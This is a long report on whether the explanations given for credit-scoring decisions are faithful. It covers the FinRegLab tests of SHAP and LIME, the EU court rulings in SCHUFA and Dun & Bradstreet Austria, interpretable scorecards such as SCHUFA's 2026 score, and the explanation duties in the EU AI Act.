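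Blattner and colleagues then picked 3,000 applicants to whom XGBoost gave more than a 10 per cent chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five companies named the four variables that had counted most against each applicant, and the researchers did the same with four free tools. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two tests of faithfulness, which they called fidelity.

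In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four variables. If the model would have approved this "neighbour", something other than those variables must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four variables, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded how far her predicted risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four variables chosen at random. These were the average results for complex models:

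| How the tool chose the four variables | Neighbours the model would approve | Change in predicted risk of default | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The four tools in the first row did well. Even the worst left only 6 per cent of neighbours approved. They also beat a harder comparison, in which the researchers changed the variables most closely correlated with the four the tool had named. LIME was not much better than chance, beating the random choice only 56 per cent of the time in the second test.

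Two more tools used SHAP but ranked the variables by absolute size, ignoring whether each had raised or lowered the predicted risk. With these tools, the model would have approved 15 to 24 per cent of the neighbours. Suppose missed payments add 6 points to an applicant's predicted risk and her long credit history subtracts 8. A tool that ignores the signs will rank her credit history first, and the lender will refuse her citing a factor that lowered her predicted risk. The same SHAP software can rank variables with or without their signs, so a regulator told only that a lender "uses SHAP" would not know which ranking it used.

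The gap between good and bad tools was much smaller for the simple models. Tools that performed poorly with 652 variables often did well with 44, so a lender that tests its software on a simple model may wrongly trust it on a complex one.

Blattner and colleagues also compared the tools' explanations with one another. Those from the good tools mostly matched, especially after the researchers grouped related variables. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late, but both would count as "mortgage delinquency". This is more encouraging than the disagreements Krishna and colleagues found. However, the good tools all used the same version of the same method, so some agreement was to be expected.

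These are strong results for SHAP, with some limits. A tool could pass the neighbour test by naming a variable the model did not use, if that variable was closely related to one it did use. The second test guards against this, because changing an unused variable has no effect on the model's output. But neither test can show that the four variables were the most important ones, and the American rule forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. The credit bureau that supplied the data required the researchers to hide the names of some variables, so they could not test the last step, in which a lender turns variables into the phrases an applicant reads.

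### Reasons that do not lead to a loan

In this part of the study, usability meant helping a refused applicant get approved within a year. Blattner and colleagues asked the companies to find a few realistic changes for each of the 3,000 applicants, ideally no more than four. They told the companies which variables can change in a year and how much they usually change. Some companies started with the variables that had the highest SHAP values and tried changes by hand or in small steps. Another looked for a group of approved applicants whom the refused applicant could most easily come to resemble, and others used automated searches for counterfactuals.

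The tools did better with simple models than with complex ones. For complex models, the proposed changes often failed to reverse the refusal unless the applicant changed many variables or changed a few by impractical amounts. Each variable carries little weight in a model with 652 of them. Even for the best tool in the fidelity tests, altering its four variables got only 15 per cent of the applicants approved. Some of those still refused were far from the threshold, so this result does not make the reasons false, but an applicant who acted on them would usually be refused again.

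Changing groups of related variables together gave applicants a more plausible path to approval. Blattner and colleagues warned that real behaviour is harder to predict than is assumed in any of these searches. An applicant told to reduce her card balances might take out a personal loan to do it, and her score might hardly improve.

The study also examined discrimination, which the duty to give reasons was meant to discourage. Some tools could identify the variables behind much of the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. But when the researchers followed companies' advice to drop a few of these variables, the gap barely narrowed and the model's predictions became significantly worse. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better.

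### The vendors' defence

Vendors dispute that their products only approximate a model. Zest AI claims that its method computes reasons from the lender's model itself. Zest AI is describing its own product, but explanation methods do differ in this way. LIME replaces the model with a surrogate, while SHAP uses the original model's outputs. The bureau's endnote treated all post-hoc methods as if they relied on surrogates.

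Even if the calculation is exact, the lender has to choose the reference group and describe the variables in words, so Zest AI's claim addresses only one objection to explanation tools.

The FinRegLab results offer vendors some support, since three of the four best sets of answers came from companies. The fourth came from free software, and Blattner and colleagues found that free tools generally did about as well as commercial ones. They did not disclose which company gave which answers, so a lender choosing a supplier cannot tell from the study whether Zest AI's product, or any other company's, was among the good ones.

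### Whether the duty changed practice

The duty to give accurate reasons seems to have influenced which models lenders use. Blattner and colleagues report that many lenders hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted limited forms of it, because they were unsure whether they could explain the results and comply with the rules. One limited form is a model that can respond to a variable in only one direction, so an extra missed payment can never improve a score. One company in the study supplied a model with this restriction on 187 of its 192 variables. The model is still too complex to read like a scorecard, but the reasons drawn from it are less likely to mislead an applicant about what would improve her score.

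There is less evidence that the duty made anyone check the explanations. Lenders had been required to give reasons for more than forty years, yet two of the five companies that named reasons for refusals used the weaker methods. This may overstate the problem, because some companies took on tasks they did not normally do for clients. Lenders may also have run private tests. But Blattner and colleagues knew of no other public, independent evaluation of these tools under consumer lending rules, so a lender that wanted to validate its software in 2022 had little to compare it with.

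The bureau could have filled this gap by adding a test to its circular. Both fidelity tests need only the lender's model and its applicants' records. They compare a tool with a random choice of variables, a low standard that some tools still failed. A bank examiner could ask a lender to run them on a sample of its refusals.

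## The EU Court of Justice on automated credit scores, 2023 to 2026

The GDPR left it unclear whether a rejected applicant could learn why she was rejected. The EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, answered this question in two cases about credit scores. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit bureau can be making an automated decision when it calculates a score, even if a bank is the one that refuses the loan. In February 2025 it ruled that people have a right to an explanation of how the company actually used their data, but it did not give them a way to check whether that explanation is true.

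### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) concerned a woman, OQ, whom a lender refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

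If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain how it calculated her score, and the lender did not know. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which noticed this gap and asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be the decision.

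Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court of Justice held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so the second condition was also met. The third depended on what banks did with the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led them to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court therefore ruled that a bureau makes an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on its score when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

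The Court also settled the older disagreement about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or merely lets people object to them. It is a prohibition, and nobody has to invoke it. A bureau whose scores count as decisions therefore needs one of the article's exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The only law that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring was a German provision on the use of scores. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, partly because it does not regulate how bureaus calculate them. The Court of Justice left that question to Wiesbaden, but added that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition. (SCHUFA told the Court that it had already erased the score in dispute, and it has since introduced a new kind of score that is easier to follow.)

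The Court of Justice of the EU did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses almost all applicants with low scores clearly meets the test, but another might refuse only half of them, after looking at their income and savings. National courts will have to decide such cases on evidence of how banks behave, which is hard for an applicant to collect.

The ruling also concerns only the score. American applicants often receive one list of the factors behind their credit score and another of the lender's reasons for its decision. If an employee at a European bank makes the final decision, the SCHUFA ruling helps the applicant get an explanation of the score but not of the bank's reasons.

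### The refused phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian woman, CK, tried to take out or extend a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

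The bureau went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it had disclosed only her score and the fact that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explains very little. Suppose a score is the average of three values, for a person's age, address and sex. The weights are equal, but a value of 90 for her address would raise her score and a value of 5 would lower it. If she knew only that the weights were equal, she could not tell which of the three counted against her.

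The information CK received was also inconsistent with her being refused, because it showed that she had very good credit. Either the bureau had sent her something other than the profile that led to the refusal, or its explanation of how it produced that profile was wrong.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the bureau had broken the GDPR. After the ruling became final, CK asked the City Council of Vienna, the body responsible for enforcing it, to do so. The council refused because it thought the bureau had already told her enough, although the bureau had added nothing since losing the case. CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court, which found clear signs that the information the bureau had given her was untrue and referred the question to the Court of Justice.

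The trial court had accepted GMAC's letter to Terry Fischl in much the same way. As far as is known, CK's case did not involve explanation software either.

### What the court's expert wanted CK to see

The Vienna court had to say exactly what the bureau must disclose, so it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list had four items, plus a fifth for checking the other four:

- the personal data that the bureau had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
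- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the bureau had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example a range of ages
- a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule

CK could have recalculated her score from the first four items. For a simple model, they amount to a scorecard with her own entries filled in, and she could have seen how a different age or address would have changed the total.

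Recalculating one score from a disclosed formula does not prove that the bureau used that formula. Suppose a bureau scores people only by address, and an applicant gets 20 points for hers. The bureau tells her that every address earns 20 points and that people over 30 get another 40, which she is too young to receive. Both formulas give her 20 points. But a neighbour aged 50 would score 20 by the real formula and 60 by the false one, so the neighbour's score would show that the bureau had lied.

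This is why the fifth item matters. The Advocate General's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), which advised the judges before they ruled, describes the expert's report more fully. The expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation. That many cases would make it hard to pass off a false formula with three or four factors. They would be much less useful for a model with hundreds of variables, since many different formulas could fit all 25 people. The bureau itself would also have supplied the list, so someone would still have had to confirm that the scores were genuine.

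Because CK would be reading 25 strangers' credit records, the Vienna court asked whether the bureau could show them to a court or authority instead.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Court began with the words of the GDPR, which differ between languages. Where the English text has "meaningful" information, the Dutch has a word for "useful" and the Romanian one for "relevant". The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. Its own phrase for the "logic involved", "procedure and principles", comes from the Czech and Polish texts. It then set out what people can demand:

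| Paragraphs | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 58 | A person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach a result such as a credit profile |
| 59 | A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible |
| 61 | She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the process does not excuse the company from explaining it |
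| 62 | In a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different data would have changed the result |
| 65 | The bureau must explain how it arrived at CK's actual profile, and any difference between that and the result it gave her |
| 74 to 76 | If a company thinks that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see |

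The last point overrode an Austrian law that normally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, because a country may not decide the outcome in advance for every case.

The Court of Justice of the EU concluded that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Wachter and colleagues had thought this reading unlikely. The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions and express their views on them, and they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons. The Court also relied on the recital that mentions an explanation.

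The Court did not adopt the expert's list. Quoting the authorities' guidelines, it said a company need not always disclose the full algorithm. It also did not mention weights, which Richard de la Tour had wanted companies to describe along with their method and criteria. SCHUFA had kept its weights from OQ, and the 2025 ruling does not clearly entitle someone in her position to see them.

Paragraph 59 probably causes less trouble for a company with a simple model. The Court objected to sending people a complex formula, but a short scorecard with a few words of guidance could be both the actual procedure and an intelligible explanation of it. A company with a complex model has to describe its procedure in simpler terms, and the description may be wrong.

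### A duty to tell the truth, without a means of checking

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so the GDPR now has something close to the American rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors a lender scored. The EU wording suits complex models slightly better than the American wording. Even if such a model has no single true reason for a refusal, the bureau followed some procedure, and a description of that procedure can be right or wrong.

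The Vienna court had also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can establish that the decision was really based on it. Otherwise, it warned, any company could give incorrect information and the right would be useless. The Court of Justice of the EU merged this question with two others into one about how much a company must explain. On verification, it discussed whether CK could check the accuracy of her personal data, and pointed out that another part of Article 15 already lets her see that data.

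Checking that personal data is accurate is different from finding out how it was used. For example, a woman can confirm that a credit bureau has her correct date of birth and address without learning whether it used either of them to refuse her.

Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter standard, under which the information should let the person check whether there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court followed him on many points and cited his opinion for the right to an explanation, but it did not include this test in its answer.

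His own proposal was difficult to apply. He would have kept algorithms out of the explanation because he thought people without technical training could not understand them, but the expert thought CK needed the formula and its input values to understand her profile. He suggested that a bureau could add anonymised examples of similar cases. He also accepted that an explanation might sometimes contain too little detail to verify, and that an authority or court would then have to decide whether the person could see more.

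A credit bureau had described CK's credit as very good, yet a phone company had refused her a contract for €10 a month. She could tell that something was wrong only because the bureau's explanation was implausible. If the bureau had told her that her address had counted against her, she would probably have believed it, and the Vienna court might never have suspected anything.

### Would a counterfactual be enough?

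In paragraph 62, the Court came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, although it did not use the term. A counterfactual at least describes the model that the bureau applied to the person, whereas a surrogate model is harder to defend because the bureau did not apply it to anyone.

But a company can choose which true counterfactual to report. If CK learned only that she would have got the contract had she been ten years older, she would not know whether the bureau had also used her address, so the explanation would not satisfy paragraph 61. The safest reading of the two paragraphs together is that a company should list the data it used and say how changes to them would have affected the result. The Court did not say how many changes the company must report, or who should choose them.

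Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had suggested that companies honour their counterfactuals for a set period. The ruling does not require this either, so a company may still refuse an applicant who makes the changes its counterfactual described.

### Two readings of the ruling

The ruling can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad reading starts from the purpose of the right to an explanation. Like Selbst and Powles, the Court tied that right to what a person can do with an explanation, in particular contest the decision. On this view, a national court should require enough detail to expose a false explanation. The SCHUFA judgment offers some support, because the Court repeated there that companies must be able to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR's basic principles, including transparency. A credit bureau that cannot show where its explanation came from would have difficulty doing that.

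On the narrow reading, CK has a right to a true statement in plain language, and someone else is responsible for checking it. The judges adopted neither the approach in the Vienna court's question nor the Advocate General's test. Loredan's "arguably" seems too cautious about whether a right to explanation exists, since the Court said directly that it does, but the word fits better when applied to what the right contains.

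The narrow reading fits the text better. It would also be tolerable if authorities regularly checked explanations. The GDPR lets them demand all the information they need from a company to do this, including the model. They could, for example, run the tests that Blattner and colleagues used on American credit software.

The trade secret procedure starts when a company believes that the information it owes someone is protected, so it will not produce such checks automatically. A bureau that sends a short, false explanation and claims no secrecy does not have to give the authority anything, and the authority will hear about the case only if the applicant complains. Even when the procedure starts, its purpose, as the Court of Justice described it, is to decide how much the person may see. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority must also verify that the company's information is accurate,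 but the Court of Justice did not answer directly.

Complaining can also take so long that few people would do it over a €10 phone contract, as CK did. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had won a final decision in Austria. It sent the case back to the administrative court in Vienna, which still had to work out what the bureau must tell her.

### The proposal to change Article 22

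Both rulings depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, because the right to learn the logic involved applies to the automated decisions described in that article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation.

The main worry was the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The Commission's wording could have made it easier for companies to justify automated decisions under that exception, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. This would have weakened the prohibition the Court described in the SCHUFA case, but it would probably not have removed the right to an explanation in Article 15.

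The member states did not take up the change. Their first compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026), deleted the amendment to Article 22 and its accompanying recital, according to EDRi. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's main points as keeping the definition of personal data, easing the use of data to train AI and changing the rules on cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22.

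For now, Article 22 still applies as the Court interpreted it. The European Parliament is due to agree its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). In its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament proposed to the package's privacy rules.

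A less prominent change in the February draft could matter more to someone like CK. It would let a company refuse a person's request for access to their personal data if it can demonstrate an "abusive intention". EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad, exploratory or meant to check whether the company is acting lawfully. A person who suspects that an explanation is false, and cannot see the model, will often have to make such a request.

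## Replacing the model with one that can be read

A credit bureau can avoid many disputes over whether its explanations are true by publishing a model that people can read. In March 2026 SCHUFA, which had defended its secret scores before Germany's Federal Court of Justice and the EU's Court of Justice, introduced a score with twelve criteria and published points for each. Most companies were still using SCHUFA's older scores when the new one came out. Some computer scientists had long argued that companies could switch to readable models without losing accuracy, and they are right about many datasets, though probably not all.

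### Rudin's argument

Rudin wants companies to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use inherently interpretable models instead. The argument has three premises:

1. A completely faithful explanation would compute everything that the model computes. It would then be a model itself, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases.
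3. When the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as a credit file, a simple model can usually predict about as well as a complex one.

The second premise holds for surrogate models, which make their own prediction for every applicant. It holds less well for counterfactuals, which can be true while leaving out nearly everything else about the model. A lender can still choose which true counterfactual to report, but publishing the model removes that choice.

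The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Rudin argues that many different models usually fit a limited set of records about equally well, and that the more of them there are, the likelier it is that one is simple. One such simple model predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the county's data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial model that can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. But both were right only about two times in three, and a simple model can match a weak model more easily than a strong one.

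*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. A company that says it needs a black box may not have looked for an alternative.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a public competition on explaining credit models. It supplied records of about 10,000 people who had applied for a credit line secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each, and asked entrants to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it.

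Rudin's team entered a model that needed no separate explanation. It sorted the 23 facts into ten groups, such as missed payments and recent inquiries, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined the ten scores. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reported that the model was as accurate as neural networks, with about 74 per cent of its predictions correct. FICO gave the team a special award. The main prize went to researchers at IBM, whose entry, a short set of rules, was also readable.

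The result supports the third premise for data like these. However, FICO had already condensed each credit history into summary facts, such as the number of months since the last missed payment, so the table already contained much of what a complex model might have discovered in the raw records.

### How an additive model works

A generalised additive model is a scorecard whose points a computer works out from the data:

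score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(residence) + f₃(credit history) + …

Each f is a curve or table that gives the points for every value of one fact. If the model predicts default, another formula usually turns the total into a probability. Anyone can plot a single curve and see, for example, that risk falls steeply over the first two years in a job and hardly changes after that.

Explainable boosting machines, which researchers at Microsoft developed, learn these curves from many small decision trees. The software fits a tiny tree to the model's current errors using income alone, adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to the model, and then does the same with residence and credit history. After repeating this cycle thousands of times, it adds up the income trees into one income curve and does the same for the other facts, so the curves give the same predictions as the trees.

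Some rules are beyond any purely additive model. The lender in an earlier example judged people with a long credit history by their income and people with a short one by their savings. Consider four of its applicants:

| History | Income | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | High | Low | Approved |
| Short | Low | High | Approved |
| Long | Low | High | Refused |
| Short | High | Low | Refused |

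Between them, the two approved applicants have one long and one short history, one high and one low income, and one high and one low level of savings. So do the two refused applicants. Any scorecard would therefore give both pairs the same combined total. But no scorecard can then make all four decisions correctly, because if both approved applicants reached the pass mark and both refused applicants missed it, the approved pair would have a higher total. An explainable boosting machine solves this by adding tables for selected pairs of facts, here history with income and history with savings. People can still read a two-dimensional table, though each extra table makes the model harder to follow.

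Reading the curves can also expose a fault in the model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained additive models on pneumonia patients and noticed that asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk of dying. Hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers could find the asthma term and change it.

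### Comparisons of accuracy

Most comparisons on tables of data support Rudin's third premise. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) compared explainable boosting machines, which are readable, with XGBoost, the model that combines many decision trees. On an income dataset, the readable model ranked a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.7 per cent for XGBoost. On a small heart disease dataset, the figures were 89.8 and 85.1 per cent. Nori and colleagues worked at Microsoft and were promoting their own software, but Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other kinds of model on 20 datasets, using 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy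 and readability.

In the American study of credit explanation tools, XGBoost predicted defaults better than a logistic regression did. XGBoost also had far more variables, so an additive model that used all 652 might have predicted as well as XGBoost, but it would have had one curve for each variable, too many for anyone to read.

Complex models have also improved since many of these comparisons. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network, trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, that beat tuned tree models on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A lender should therefore test a readable model against current complex models. Accuracy matters to applicants too, because a less accurate scorecard will wrongly refuse more of them, even if it gives each one the true reason.

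### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA's new score, which consumers have been able to see since 17 March 2026, is an additive model that sums points from twelve tables to give a total between 100 and 999. Its criteria include payment failures, recent inquiries and new instalment loans. The old scores used about 250 pieces of data, according to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, or about 100 criteria, according to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. SCHUFA had long used logistic regression, a fairly simple method, so its scores were probably a black box more because of secrecy than complexity.

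Suppose a woman has never missed a payment, has had a bank contract for 21 years (for which SCHUFA gives the maximum of 69 points), and has no credit card. She then gets her first card. These are her points on four of the twelve criteria:

| | Before | Just after | After 7 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment failures | 264 | 264 | 264 | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
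| Oldest credit card | 24 | 0 | 14 | 23 |
| Account and card inquiries in the past year | 117 | 82 | 82 | 117 |
| Total for these four | 474 | 415 | 429 | 473 |

Getting the card immediately lowers her score by 59 points. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people with no credit card but none to people in their first six months with one. According to SCHUFA, a single application in the past year also reduces the points for inquiries from 117 to 82. After 14 months she is still one point below her original score, although she will eventually get up to 81 points for having the card.

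She could have worked all this out before applying. The sums are as simple as those in the American scorecard method of 1982, but nobody has to choose a reference group or pick out four reasons for her, because she can see her points on all twelve criteria.

There is less evidence on how well the score predicts. Huertas reports that SCHUFA says the score is highly accurate and that business customers' tests confirm this, but gives no figure. SCHUFA also says that 83 per cent of people stay in the same score class, while 9 per cent move up and 8 per cent move down. If so, most of the old data made little difference to most people's class, which fits Rudin's argument. But these figures measure agreement with the old scores, so they cannot show which score was right about the 17 per cent who moved.

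### Which score the company used

A readable score explains a refusal only if the company relied on it. In March 2026, around a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's old industry scores were using the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers, according to SCHUFA. It expected half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to be using the new score by the end of the year. The trade body BIIA reported that SCHUFA had earlier postponed the public launch because too few companies had switched. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, and the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028.

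Until then, someone can check every point in her new score and still have been refused because of an old score she can't see. The published score would then be a plausible explanation of a decision that came from another model.

Other scores may remain in use for longer. Hesse describes an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Lenders request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also buy data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. The trade-press commentary *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) agrees that banks need more than one, since a €500,000 mortgage carries different risks from a €5,000 loan. But it criticises SCHUFA for advertising transparency while selling information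 that consumers do not see in the same form. A mortgage score does not need to be secret, and SCHUFA could publish the points for it too.

### What people complained about

The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score from advice centres between March and May 2026. Its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) warns that these were particularly striking cases, so they do not show how common the problems are.

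Some people could not find out why their score had fallen. One had moved up under the old system and dropped sharply a day later under the new one. The published points cannot fully explain such a fall, because the earlier scoring method is still secret. Others asked SCHUFA for details and got only general information or no reply.

Other people knew the criteria and thought they were unfair. One person with more than €300,000 available and no debts had a score of 695. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for a short history, and several people complained that switching to a cheaper bank or phone company counted against them. A faithful explanation lets people argue about the rule SCHUFA actually applies, though it won't settle these complaints.

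Another person disputed the recorded age of a home address. SCHUFA would correct it only after receiving an official certificate that the person would have to pay for. Some people also felt they had to plan their contracts around the score. If many people start keeping old credit cards just for the points, the age of a card will probably predict repayment less well.

### Why SCHUFA changed its score

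SCHUFA explained the change by saying that its previous scores dated from 2016, that small loans and comparison websites had since become more common, and that people wanted more control over their data. It did not mention any court ruling, but Huertas thinks the EU rulings had made the old approach untenable. The dates suggest that public criticism came first and that the courts added to it.

After years of criticism, SCHUFA started a transparency campaign in 2022 and offered a score simulator that Basic Thinking (2022) considered superficial. The campaign began before the EU court ruled against SCHUFA's position in December 2023, although the case had been pending since 2021. The ruling gave SCHUFA a strong reason to explain more, because it made the bureau responsible for explaining scores that lenders rely on heavily. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is very unlikely to have prompted the new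 score's design, because it came in February 2025 and companies could use the score from April.

Legislation had an influence mainly before it took effect. The German government approved a draft rule on credit scoring in February 2024, but the final version, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect only in November 2026. SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most since 20 November 2026, according to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026). The new score had already been public for eight months by then.

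None of this required a simple model. SCHUFA could have kept its old data and added explanation software, as some American lenders do. Public distrust is a more likely reason for choosing twelve criteria, since people can check a short sum without trusting SCHUFA.

Legal pressure also has limits. In October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four cases about SCHUFA's disclosures and sent the cases back to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). Nicolas (2026) writes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the right to more detail depends on whether a company based its decision largely on the score. Hubrig (2026) argues in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that the rulings are still relevant even though SCHUFA is replacing its old model. They could matter most for scores SCHUFA has not published, such as its mortgage score.

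### Images and language

A table of points works for credit because each criterion, unlike a pixel, means something by itself. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so assigning fixed points for brightness in the top left corner will not help to find it. Words mean more than pixels, but a model that only adds points for each word cannot distinguish "the food was good, not bad" from "the food was bad, not good". Nobody has built a readable model that can write or answer questions as large language models do.

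Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models might replace black boxes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarity scores. A person can follow the addition, but a neural network still computes the scores. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) shows that these scores can differ from the similarities people see and can change when an image is compressed.

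*The Secrets of Machine Learning* describes handwriting recognition and labelling images on the internet as low-stakes uses, where a black box does less harm. Reading X-rays is a high-stakes use of the same technology, and a hospital cannot replace the neural network that reads them with a model made of twelve tables of points.

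## Explanation and transparency duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 lets companies use black-box models for high-stakes decisions if they supply certain information about the models. A hospital may use a neural network to read X-rays, and a bank may use one to score loan applicants. The Act divides the work of explaining such a system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. It also gives some people a right to an explanation from the deployer, but it contains no test of whether an explanation is true. In July 2026, just before most of these duties were due to start, the EU postponed them until December 2027 or later.

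### Who owes what to whom

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and there are two ways for a system to count as one. It may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone is creditworthy. (The list leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.)

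| Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use | Article 13 |
| Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation | Article 11, Annex IV |
| Provider | The deployer's staff who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand the system and overrule it | Article 14 |
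| Deployer | People affected by decisions | Notice that it is using a high-risk system on them | Article 26 |
| Deployer | An affected person who asks | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 |

Article 13 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output and any information deployers need to interpret it. Because of that qualifier, a provider whose system cannot give reasons for individual scores might argue that it has nothing to report on those last two items.

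The technical documentation reveals more, but the provider prepares it for the authorities. It must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and how much its parameters matter. For credit models, the provider assesses its own compliance, so an authority may not read the documentation until someone complains.

Under Article 14, the people who supervise the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard that output when necessary. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's answer. A chart of attributions could help them interpret the output but also worsen automation bias, since explanations in several experiments made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

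Article 86 applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. If a neural network misread a patient's X-ray, the patient would usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because medical devices are classified as high-risk through Annex I instead. The provider would still have to give the hospital instructions for using the system.

### What changed after the 2021 draft

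The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act treated AI much like other products that need safety rules. It already required providers to write documentation and to make output interpretable for "users", its word for deployers, but it required nothing similar for the people those users made decisions about.

The European Parliament added a right to an explanation in June 2023. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, trace Article 86 to this amendment and see it as a departure from the Act's focus on product safety. The negotiators kept the right but narrowed it in several ways:

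- Parliament wanted deployers to explain the "main parameters" of a decision and the input data related to it. The final text asks for the "main elements of the decision taken" and does not mention input data.
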